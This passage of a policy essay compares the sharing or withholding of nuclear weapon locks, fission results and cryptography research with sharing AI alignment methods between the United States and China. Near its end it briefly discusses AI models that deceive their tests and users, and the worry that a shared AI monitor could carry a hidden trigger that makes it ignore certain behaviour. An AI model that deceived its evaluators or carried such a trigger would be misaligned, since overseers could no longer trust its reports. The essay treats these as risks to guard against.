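One objection was that a state with safer weapons might put them on higher alert. The best evidence in this history for such risk compensation comes from the United States. According to Bellovin, American generals came to accept PALs because the locks let them place small nuclear weapons near the front line with less danger that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Nobody seems to have worked out whether the locks raised or lowered the total risk, given that some weapons were moved to more dangerous places.

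Soviet forces also became readier to fire in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began keeping missiles in silos with their warheads attached. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, attributes this to new missiles that could stay ready for long periods and doesn't mention locks as a cause.

Another worry was that a rival who understood American locks could defeat them. The risk depends on the lock. Bellovin describes a principle of good design that the device shouldn't contain its own secret, so that an enemy who takes it apart still can't learn how to arm the weapon. The early locks didn't meet this standard. But according to Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos employee who visited Chinese nuclear sites, Chinese scientists who asked about PALs in the early 1990s were willing to take an older generation that American forces had probably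 stopped using. Explaining those locks would have put few, if any, American weapons at risk.

The recipients also had fears. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch that would let Washington disable their weapons in a war. The United States probably could not have reassured them, because a state that can't build such a lock will also struggle to inspect one. A Chinese institute turned down a joint experiment on detecting nuclear tests because the results might have revealed the power of China's past tests.

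One way to address these fears is to share ideas and criticism and let the recipient build the device itself, as in negative guidance. This protects the giver's designs and gives the giver no chance to install a kill switch, but it takes far longer than shipping a finished device.

### Why complicated locks needed trust

Ding's argument explains why Chinese scientists confused PALs with a different technique, as recalled by a chief scientist at Sandia, the American laboratory that developed the locks. It also explains why the two sides spent part of their time compiling a glossary. Ding thinks they were still learning each other's terms when the Cox report appeared.

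American and Russian weapons scientists had got past this stage. In 1988, before the Soviet Union broke up, they measured nuclear explosions together at each other's test sites. Their laboratories began exchanging visits in 1992, and both sides had decades of experience with very large arsenals. When an American said that a design wouldn't work, the Russian usually knew enough to guess why and had some reason to believe the claim.

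Distrust and tacit knowledge are different obstacles, though they often occur together. Two engineers who trust each other may still fail to transfer a method because one of them doesn't know which details matter, or they may understand each other and say nothing because either could go to prison for talking. Years of joint work on less sensitive problems help with both, since people learn what their colleagues know and what they can't discuss.

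On this account, a government that decides in a crisis to share a complicated safety method may be unable to, because the people who would have to share it have never met.

### What a former director of Los Alamos saw in China

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is a first-hand account of the Chinese case. Hecker directed Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997. His account supports Ding on the value of personal ties, but puts more weight than Ding does on politics as a reason China never got the locks.

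China's interest began well before the 1990s. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

The legal argument was open to question. The treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to give any country nuclear weapons or control over them. But its ban on helping others to make weapons covers only countries that had not tested a bomb before 1967. That included Pakistan but not China, which had tested one in 1964. Lawyers could also argue about whether a lock counts as part of a weapon. Either way, Washington turned China down before American and Chinese engineers could find out whether they understood each other.

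By 1994 Hecker had good reason to think China needed help. He and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had focused on making the weapons reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire or crash. They also seemed to use explosives easier to set off by accident than the newest American kind.

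His Chinese hosts were particularly interested in working on weapons safety, and he recommended it to Washington, along with basic science, which he considered the best place to start building trust. The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. He writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories had to work within these limits, and lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

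This complicates Ding's explanation. American and Chinese engineers lacked the trust that a complicated lock would have required, but partly because officials had kept them from building that trust. The Russian program began with looser supervision, at a time when American officials feared what might happen to Soviet weapons. If the missing trust resulted from a political choice, willingness to share explains more of the difference between the two cases than it first appears.

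### The Cox report and what ended with it

The congressional investigation began in 1998 by examining American companies that had used Chinese rockets to launch satellites. That October it widened to include spying at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. The committee, led by Representative Christopher Cox, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

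A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons program. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to assess the safety value of scientific contacts rather than simply end them. Hecker says the government ignored this advice, and that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. The people who distrusted the exchanges were right that China was stealing secrets, but that doesn't show that China got them through the exchanges.

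China then broke off contact with the American laboratories. When the head of the US nuclear weapons agency proposed resuming it in 2003, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked him to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the Obama administration didn't meet the condition either. According to Hecker, the Cox report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, because even their friends and families came to believe that they had merely copied American work. The exchanges between the weapons laboratories have not resumed.

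Civilian cooperation did better. Before the 2008 Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material near the venues. China later opened a large training center for nuclear security with American help. It is unclear how much of this reached China's weapons complex. Hecker says in one place that the Americans can't be sure because they lost their direct contacts. Elsewhere he says he believes security improved at all Chinese nuclear sites, but this is more of an informed hope, since he infers it from links between Chinese civilian and military institutes.

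The Americans also lost one of their few sources of information on the Chinese weapons program, along with early discussions of weapon safety and how to verify a nuclear test ban.

China also had a partner in Russia. The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together in the early 1990s, and a 2020 letter from a Chinese laboratory describes the cooperation as continuing. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, in which case the American refusal kept nothing from China. The Russian sources Hecker cites mention plenty of joint work on the science behind nuclear weapons but very little on the safety and security topics that the Americans cared about most, so a refusal can push a rival toward a partner that is less interested in safety.

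### Evidence for the skeptics

Hecker thinks cooperation was the right course, but some of what he reports would make a skeptic more cautious. In October 1994, the head of China's weapons laboratory hosted him in Mianyang. The laboratory carried out a nuclear test that same week without telling the visitors. The Chinese scientists had said they needed a few more tests to improve the safety of their weapons. According to a later history that Hecker cites, this test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads that eventually let China put several on one missile.

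The scientists may have been telling the truth about safety. China reported a successful test of less sensitive explosives in July 1996, and the same series of tests made its warheads lighter, smaller and safer. This worries people who would withhold safety research, because the work that made the weapons safer also made them more useful, and an outsider could not separate the two.

He also argues that Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories recruited people, tied experiments to computer models and combined basic science with weapons research. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory on similar lines, and the laboratory now has a staff of 23,000. He thinks this shows that China succeeded mainly through its own efforts. But knowing how to run a good laboratory is also tacit knowledge, and a rival can use it for any purpose. Ding considers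 years of close contact necessary for sharing a complicated lock, and during those years a visitor also learns how to run a weapons program.

It is hard to judge how much this contributed. Most of the rebuilding came after the exchanges had ended, and China could also learn from published research and from the many scientists who had studied in the West.

### Did the Soviet Union use the idea?

People who favor sharing cite the Soviet case most readily, as Rendall and colleagues do for alignment research, but it isn't certain that the shared idea changed anything. Ding reports a belief that the Soviet Union had adopted PALs by the end of the 1960s. Podvig says only that early Soviet weapons had no such blocking devices and that these came "much later". Bellovin writes that the United States offered its technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, and that the Soviets declined, preferring to have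 "people watching people who watched still other people". According to other accounts, the Soviets developed a similar system of their own.

These statements could all be roughly true. The Soviet Union might have locked some of its weapons by 1970, turned down American hardware and extended its own locks over the following decades. It may also have had little need at first for a lock on each warhead, because it kept most warheads in guarded storage, away from the missiles and aircraft. Its later command system served part of the purpose of a lock, because in peacetime the missiles physically could not carry out a launch order until the country's leaders had sent a preliminary command.

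The American speech may have helped, or the Soviet Union may have been heading toward tight central control anyway. Podvig warns that there is almost no documentary record of Soviet nuclear accidents and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Nobody can count the accidents that locks prevented, but no one appears to have shown that telling the Soviets about PALs harmed the United States.

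### How far four cases can carry the argument

The comparison is weak, as most small sets of historical cases are, because the cases differ in several ways at once. Russia had closer ties to American scientists than China did. It also had nuclear experience comparable to the Americans', with 715 Soviet tests to 1,054 American ones, while China had done about 45. The Soviet government had just collapsed, and Washington badly wanted to keep thousands of warheads from going missing. China had crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and by the mid-1990s many in Washington suspected it of spying. Any of these differences might have produced the same results, even if tacit knowledge played no part.

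The United States refused China's request for older locks, although it had shared simple locks with the Soviet Union 30 years earlier. Complexity doesn't explain that refusal, so politics, law or fear of a scandal must have been enough to stop the transfer in this case. But those reasons don't explain why help for Russia depended so much on engineers who could guide each other by hints. Ding's explanation accounts better for how complicated sharing works once governments permit it than for why they refuse.

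The four cases also involve only one giver, the United States. A country with different laws and less to lose might have behaved differently. Russia's cooperation with China would be an obvious comparison, but too little about it is public. People recalling events from decades earlier, as Ding's interviewees and Hecker do, tend to favor the projects they worked on. Hecker spent much of his career promoting laboratory exchanges.

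### A permissive action link for AI

People have called for a "permissive action link for AI". Taken literally, this would be a lock that prevents a model from running, or a cluster of chips from training one, without authorization. It could stop a thief from using stolen model weights, but it wouldn't stop an authorized model from deceiving its users. A permissive action link only controls who may use a weapon, and nuclear weapons have no aims of their own. Most alignment research is about what an AI system does after someone has unlocked it.

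PALs are also easier to justify sharing than some alignment methods, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, while RLHF and Alibaba's monitor against cheating both made models more useful. So a government that was right to share PALs could still be right to withhold some alignment methods. But PALs do raise one of the same fears as alignment. A PAL lets a ruler keep weapons from disloyal officers, much as an obedient AI might let a ruler do without loyal soldiers. American officials were willing to give the Soviet leadership that kind of control because they feared a rogue launch more.

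The difference between the early and late locks applies fairly well to AI safety methods. Some of these methods resemble the coded switch of 1962. A paper on a better deception detector might give enough detail for a competent laboratory in Beijing to build its own without meeting the authors. This kind of method is easy to share and difficult to keep secret for long, since one conversation can give it away.

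Other methods are more like the later PALs. Suppose a laboratory prevents deception by choosing its training examples carefully, changing the rewards at several stages, watching for new kinds of cheating and repeating the cycle whenever a test fails. It could publish every step and still leave out what its staff have learned about which warning signs matter. To help a rival make this work, the laboratory might have to examine the rival's training data and failures and explain its own, which would show each side how the other makes its models capable.

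A government that does nothing is already largely withholding methods of this kind. Sharing them would take a program with people, money and years of preparation, and Hecker's experience suggests that a scandal could end it suddenly. The program would also transfer more than safety knowledge. If American and Chinese engineers spent two years working together to make a training process safer, the engineers on the weaker side would probably learn a good deal about training.

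AI researchers have some advantages over the weapons scientists of the 1990s. American and Chinese researchers already write many papers together, often studied at the same universities and use the same software, so they are unlikely to need a glossary of technical terms. Chinese companies also train their own advanced models, so their engineers could use a hint that a certain approach fails. The two countries' shared expertise is now closer to that of the United States and Russia in 1994 than to their own in the 1990s, but their political relations are closer to those they had in 1999.

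Negative guidance might therefore work for AI. A laboratory could warn a rival that the rival's planned safety test misses a known kind of deception, without revealing its own test. The warning would let the rival avoid a dangerous mistake and would probably reveal less than a published method. It would still show that the first laboratory had seen that deception in one of its own models, and a suspicious rival might take it for an attempt to slow its work.

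The fear of a hidden kill switch would also return if an American company offered China a finished AI monitor. Engineers can inspect ordinary computer code, although they may miss a well-hidden flaw, but a trained model is much harder to inspect. Chinese engineers could not rule out a secret trigger that made the monitor ignore certain behavior. They would have more reason to trust a published method for training a monitor on their own computers with their own data.

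## Fission and cryptography research kept secret

A result in basic research is easier to share than a complicated nuclear lock, which was hard to share even between governments that wanted to. The result may be a single number or an idea that fits on a page, so it spreads easily, and rivals who never receive it can look for it in their own laboratories. Nuclear physicists tried to keep such results secret from 1939 on, and government mathematicians tried to do the same with cryptography in the 1970s.

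### Szilard and Joliot

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted nuclear research kept secret years before anyone knew how to release the energy in an atom. From 1933 he looked for a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The British physicists he approached thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he was after money, according to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the participants' papers and interviews. They were right that the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind would not work.

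In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned that neutrons could split uranium. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus released enough new neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on this secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

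On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. According to his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and not publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. He also wrote that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

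The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to delay publication. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris, proposing that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would get copies. Leading British physicists and the main American competitors agreed, as did Niels Bohr, though he doubted the plan would work.

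Joliot refused in early April. He disliked secrecy on principle. His team expected power stations long before bombs, and needed to be first in order to raise money for them. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department. They also thought the secret was out, because they had read an American press release that wrongly said a group in Washington had already made their discovery. The scheme then collapsed, and the Columbia papers appeared too. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, Smyth counts Fermi among the physicists behind the restriction, but the papers Weart used show that Fermi opposed it and went along because the others outvoted him.

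On 22 April the journal *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Columbia's estimate of two was closer to the true figure of about 2.5, but the French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office.

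If Joliot had agreed, those letters might have come some months later. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment, which needed a strong source of radioactivity and some ingenuity. But two chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, so German physicists would hardly have ignored the next question for years.

### Censorship by mail

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. Szilard asked the American government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

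Szilard had already held back his own long paper on how to build a reactor. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard knew this was a sacrifice for someone without a reputation, and had suggested a fund to pay young physicists who gave up a publication. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper arguing that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would itself split. The element was plutonium. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it, and he agreed to delay publication.

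Then, on 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of Turner's process. They hadn't seen its connection to fission. Someone could have warned them only by explaining why the result mattered, which would have let more people in on the secret. Physicists as far away as Britain complained about the publication.

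That helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was writing to journal editors to propose a voluntary plan. Authors would send papers on fission to his committee. Its members would read them by mail, release the harmless ones and pass the rest to a small group. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, 18 months before the United States entered the war. The *Physical Review* printed the withheld research in 1946, as APS News (2024) reports.

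The censorship of these results was itself public. *Time* reported it, and added that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because so little unclassified research was left to print.

### Did a missing number mislead Germany?

The most famous result that American physicists withheld is a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Graphite would work only if carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Physicists express this absorption as a cross section, a kind of target area measured in millibarns.

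In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption cross section at 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a chain reaction in graphite. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the group, sided with Szilard. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite from Siemens, the purest that Germany made in quantity. They measured 9.2 millibarns and, after subtracting what the impurities seemed to absorb, got 7.5 for carbon itself, just under the 7.8 above which a colleague had calculated that no chain reaction was possible. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the Germans turned to heavy water but never got enough of it.

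Weart thought that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, disagree. They went back to the German reports and recalculated both sides' measurements with modern data:

| Graphite | Absorption as measured (millibarns) | Absorption, corrected | Impurities, corrected (as parts per million of boron) |
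|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, United States | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

All the wartime figures are about a fifth too high because both countries used the same wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Even after correction, the Siemens graphite is much worse than any of the American kinds, mainly because of boron, a strong neutron absorber. Bothe had looked for impurities by burning a sample and testing the ash, but much of the boron escaped as vapor. Fermi tried the same test that month and was equally puzzled by the result.

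The Germans also found out about the boron without American help, when Wilhelm Hanle detected it in April 1941. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the impurities but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany was severely short of coke, the raw material for graphite, because the steel industry needed it and imports of good American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940. The Americans found a refinery in Pennsylvania with unusually clean coke, ran the furnaces hotter and gave the work the highest war priority. They had a working reactor in December 1942.

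If Bothe had known Fermi's number in 1940, he would have had good reason to blame his sample rather than carbon itself. He might then have prompted a search for cleaner graphite while supplies were a little better, and a Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have provided a small quantity. But the American reactor needed about 250 tons. Park and colleagues have the stronger case, and the withheld number probably made much less difference than Weart supposed.

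German secrecy may have done Bothe as much harm as American secrecy. The army circulated reports only to those who needed to know, and he apparently never learned directly of Hanle's finding. With that finding and the slightly better scattering value he used in 1944, he could have arrived at about 5.0 millibarns, almost the figure the Americans were using. Withholding the measurement may also have misled America's British allies. British physicists followed the lead of French refugees who had joined them, favoring heavy water and regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

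The Americans couldn't hide everything about graphite because they had to buy it. Szilard asked suppliers for four tons of the purest kind, apparently more than anyone in America had ever ordered. A physicist at one manufacturer knew what neutrons do in carbon, and people in the company began to speculate.

It is hard to say whether the wider secrecy about the American project kept Germany from learning of it. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found very little published on the question. He points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that the secrecy worked, because the Germans could have known about the American project but not believed it, or not told the right people.

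### Flerov notices the silence

The missing papers had a different effect in the Soviet Union. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and the *Physical Review* printed their report. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, repeats a Soviet recollection that the lack of American reaction was a clue.

After Germany invaded in June 1941, Flerov joined the army and later serviced reconnaissance aircraft. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he looked for foreign papers on uranium in his spare time. They had appeared regularly before the war, but now he found none. He concluded that other countries had classified the subject because they were building a bomb. He wrote about this to his former teacher Igor Kurchatov, to Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science for the wartime government, and in April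 1942 to Stalin.

Kaftanov later called the letters an essential reason for starting the Soviet program. But it is unclear whether Stalin saw the one addressed to him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and he had other sources. A Soviet agent in London had reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Soviet intelligence also obtained the secret British report that found a bomb feasible, according to the 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. Stalin approved the resumption of uranium research on 28 September 1942. Given this intelligence, he would probably have done so without Flerov's letters.

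Flerov was still right, and he had no access to secret material. He could infer from the silence that somebody thought the subject worth hiding, though not how to build a bomb. The same censorship that may have kept a useful number from German physicists thus let a Soviet physicist realize there was a race. To prevent this, Breit's committee would have needed to keep a steady supply of dull uranium papers in print. It did let some harmless ones through, but evidently not enough.

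Openness could also alert a rival. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), another account of Holloway's book, Soviet scientists learned from a 1940 *New York Times* article that American and German work was advancing.

### What espionage was worth

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos from 1944, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. He explained implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates, and supplied a sketch with dimensions.

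Stolen research is awkward to use. Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet program, could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he presented the ideas in seminars as suggestions and let the others work on them. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected the stolen material was a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. The bomb's designers checked everything for themselves because they couldn't be sure Fuchs's description was reliable.

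The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Carnegie Quarterly reports estimates that it could have had one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean that spying saved two or three years. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, estimate that it saved about one year, but they work at the institute that Kurchatov founded and have some reason to stress the physicists' part. By either estimate, perfect American secrecy would only have delayed the end of the American monopoly. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work, and the American government had published a good deal about how in an official report.

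The secret of the hydrogen bomb was kept better than that of the atomic bomb, but it mattered less. Fuchs passed on ideas from a meeting he had attended before leaving Los Alamos, but they were misleading. Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Soviet physicists developed their own design and tested it in 1953, and in 1955 they tested a more powerful one with features similar to the American design.

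### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

In an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so they have to exchange it safely beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes the need for that exchange. Anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's published key, but only the receiver's private key can decrypt it. A related method lets two strangers agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper hears everything they say.

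For example, Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly chooses 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and announces the remainder, which is 8. Bob secretly chooses 15 and gets 19 in the same way. Alice then raises Bob's 19 to the power of 6, Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of 15, and both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has heard 23, 5, 8 and 19, and would have to work back from 8 to Alice's 6. This is easy with 23 but extremely hard with a prime number hundreds of digits long.

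James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible, according to the US National Security Agency's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* reports that Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973, essentially the one now called RSA, and that Malcolm Williamson found a method in 1974 very like the key exchange Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman later published. This work was secret, and Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of it when they published the idea of public-key cryptography and their exchange method in 1976. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came up with RSA the following year.

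GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, until December 1997. Its lead over the public lasted six years for the general idea, four for RSA and two for the key exchange. After that, it was hiding only the fact that it had been first.

Diffie picked up hints in the early 1980s, after the NSA's director claimed his agency had discovered the method even earlier. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that he later accepted the British claim to parallel invention.

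GCHQ doesn't seem to have gained much. The computers of the early 1970s were slow, and an army or an embassy can send its keys by courier. The people who badly needed public-key cryptography were strangers doing business over a network, whom GCHQ didn't serve. LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists* gives a reason for the secrecy unrelated to mathematics, which is that disclosure would have revealed how closely GCHQ was working with the NSA. The inventors went without credit for more than 20 years, and Ellis died a few weeks before the announcement. The public lost little, because Diffie and Hellman were so close behind. If they had worked on something else, secure commerce on the internet might have come much later.

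### An attack that the designers of DES kept quiet

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s, and the US government adopted it in 1977 for its unclassified data. Banks and other companies soon used it too. The NSA had advised on the design, and neither the agency nor IBM would explain the values in the cipher's internal tables, called S-boxes. The key was also suspiciously short, at 56 bits. Many academics suspected that the NSA had built in a secret weakness.

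In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares how the encrypted versions differ. In a weak cipher, some differences appear more often than they would by chance, which reveals parts of the key. The method quickly broke several ciphers, including FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Even an improved version of the attack needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break DES, which made it useless in practice. Small changes to the S-boxes made DES far weaker.

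Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries.

This secret lasted 16 years and was probably of some use. Anyone who designed a cipher then without knowing about the attack risked producing one that the NSA could break. This happened to the designers of FEAL and left their customers exposed, although only the NSA knows whether it ever exploited the weakness.

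The secrecy also damaged the NSA's credibility. The S-boxes were stronger than outsiders could have known, but the agency couldn't say so without revealing the attack they were designed to resist. An AI laboratory that protects its models against a kind of deception it won't describe would have the same trouble persuading anyone that the protection works. But the academics were right to worry about the short key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

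### The NSA asks to see papers first

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the professional body for electrical engineers to warn that publishing or presenting cryptography research might break arms export laws. He wrote as a private citizen, but the letter alarmed researchers, some of whom were due to speak at a conference that October. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented the work of two of his students himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

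The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then tried to reach an agreement. A study group of academics and officials recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing. The agency could ask for changes, which the researchers could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the restraints unnecessary.

This looks much like Breit's committee, but the physicists of 1940 feared a German bomb and wanted censorship themselves. The cryptographers of 1981 mostly agreed to review to avoid something worse, and many thought the country would be safer if everyone had good ciphers. In 1989, after the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast new ciphers, his employer, Xerox, held it back. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Voluntary secrecy had worked in 1940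 because almost every physicist who mattered took part, and by 1989 nobody could count on cryptographers to cooperate that widely.

### Weak ciphers for foreigners, and what became of them

The American government could not keep strong encryption secret once academics had published it, so it restricted exports of the software. In the 1990s American companies could generally sell abroad only products with weakened keys, usually limited to 40 bits for ordinary ciphers. Exported browsers exchanged those keys using numbers of at most 512 bits, about 155 digits.

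The export version of the Netscape browser used 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, decrypted a message from it by trying keys until one worked. The search took eight days on about 120 ordinary workstations. Foreign companies were free to write stronger software from the published papers, and some did.

The US government dropped most of its export limits on encryption in 2000. By then the weak ciphers were part of the standard that browsers and websites use to communicate, because American sites had to serve customers with export browsers. The option stayed in the software for another 15 years, although hardly anyone needed it.

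In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website changes the browser's opening message to ask for export-grade RSA. The site sends a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had never asked for it. The attacker can then factor the key in about seven hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many sites used the same weak key for days, so an attacker who broke one key could read a lot of traffic.

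When the researchers announced the attack, about 37% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates would accept the export option. The share was just under 10% among secure sites at the million most popular addresses. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable.

Two months later another group published Logjam, an attack on the kind of exchange that Alice and Bob used. The fault was in the standard itself, so the attack worked even against browsers without bugs. About 8% of secure sites among the top million still offered the 512-bit export version, and 82% of these used the same prime number. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection to any of the sites that used it in about a minute. These made up 7% of secure sites among the top million.

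These percentages measure exposure, and nobody has shown that criminals or spies used either attack before the researchers found it. The attacker also had to be able to alter the traffic. But the rules, which were meant to keep foreign communications readable in the 1990s, were still endangering Americans in 2015.

### Which case is closer to alignment research

| | How long it held | Did a rival find it independently? | What the secret-keeper gained | Who bore the cost |
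|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, from 1940 | A year or two before Soviet spies got much of it, and until 1946 for many papers | Germany partly did, and the Soviet Union would have by about 1952 | Possibly some German confusion, but little extra time against the Soviet Union | Young physicists, and British scientists who favored heavy water |
| Public-key methods | Two to six years as a lead, 27 as a secret | Yes | Very little | The inventors |
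| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 years | Yes | Probably easier code-breaking | Users of weaker ciphers, and the NSA's reputation |
| Strong encryption under export limits | The methods were already public | Foreign companies could use the published papers | Some years of easier eavesdropping | Foreign users at first, then websites everywhere |

Alignment research looks more like cryptography than like fission. Both alignment methods and ciphers go into commercial products, and people trust them more after outsiders have tried to break them. The closest parallel is differential cryptanalysis, because knowing about it was like knowing a way that AI models deceive their tests. A laboratory with that knowledge can quietly fix its own model and leave everyone else's exposed, as IBM did with DES. Deliberately leaving a rival with the less safe version of a technology is risky, as the export rules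 showed, because the two sides' systems may later have to work together.

The NSA gained from weak foreign ciphers because it could read the messages. The United States gains nothing similar from a Chinese model that deceives its Chinese operators, and if the model is powerful enough, it endangers Americans too. The NSA's best reason for secrecy therefore mostly doesn't apply to alignment research, apart from the fear that sharing it would make a rival's systems fit to deploy. Testing also differs, because Biham and Shamir could study DES with ordinary computers and their results apply to every copy of it, while a deception test that works on today's models may fail on next year's.

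Secrets about alignment would probably also leak or become obsolete faster than the one about DES. Few people outside government worked on ciphers in the 1970s, yet they took only a few years to catch up on public-key methods. Thousands of researchers now work on AI in many countries, and Chinese developers are only months behind.

Fission research is a poor comparison for AI safety research because it led to the weapon itself and had little to do with making it safe. An alignment method may also need rebuilding for each model, whereas a physical constant is the same in Chicago and Heidelberg. But the graphite episode fits one part of the AI race quite well. Germany was held back more by its lack of clean coke than by its lack of the right measurement, and China has much less computing power than the United States. Withholding a paper may therefore matter less than whether the rival has the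 resources to use it.

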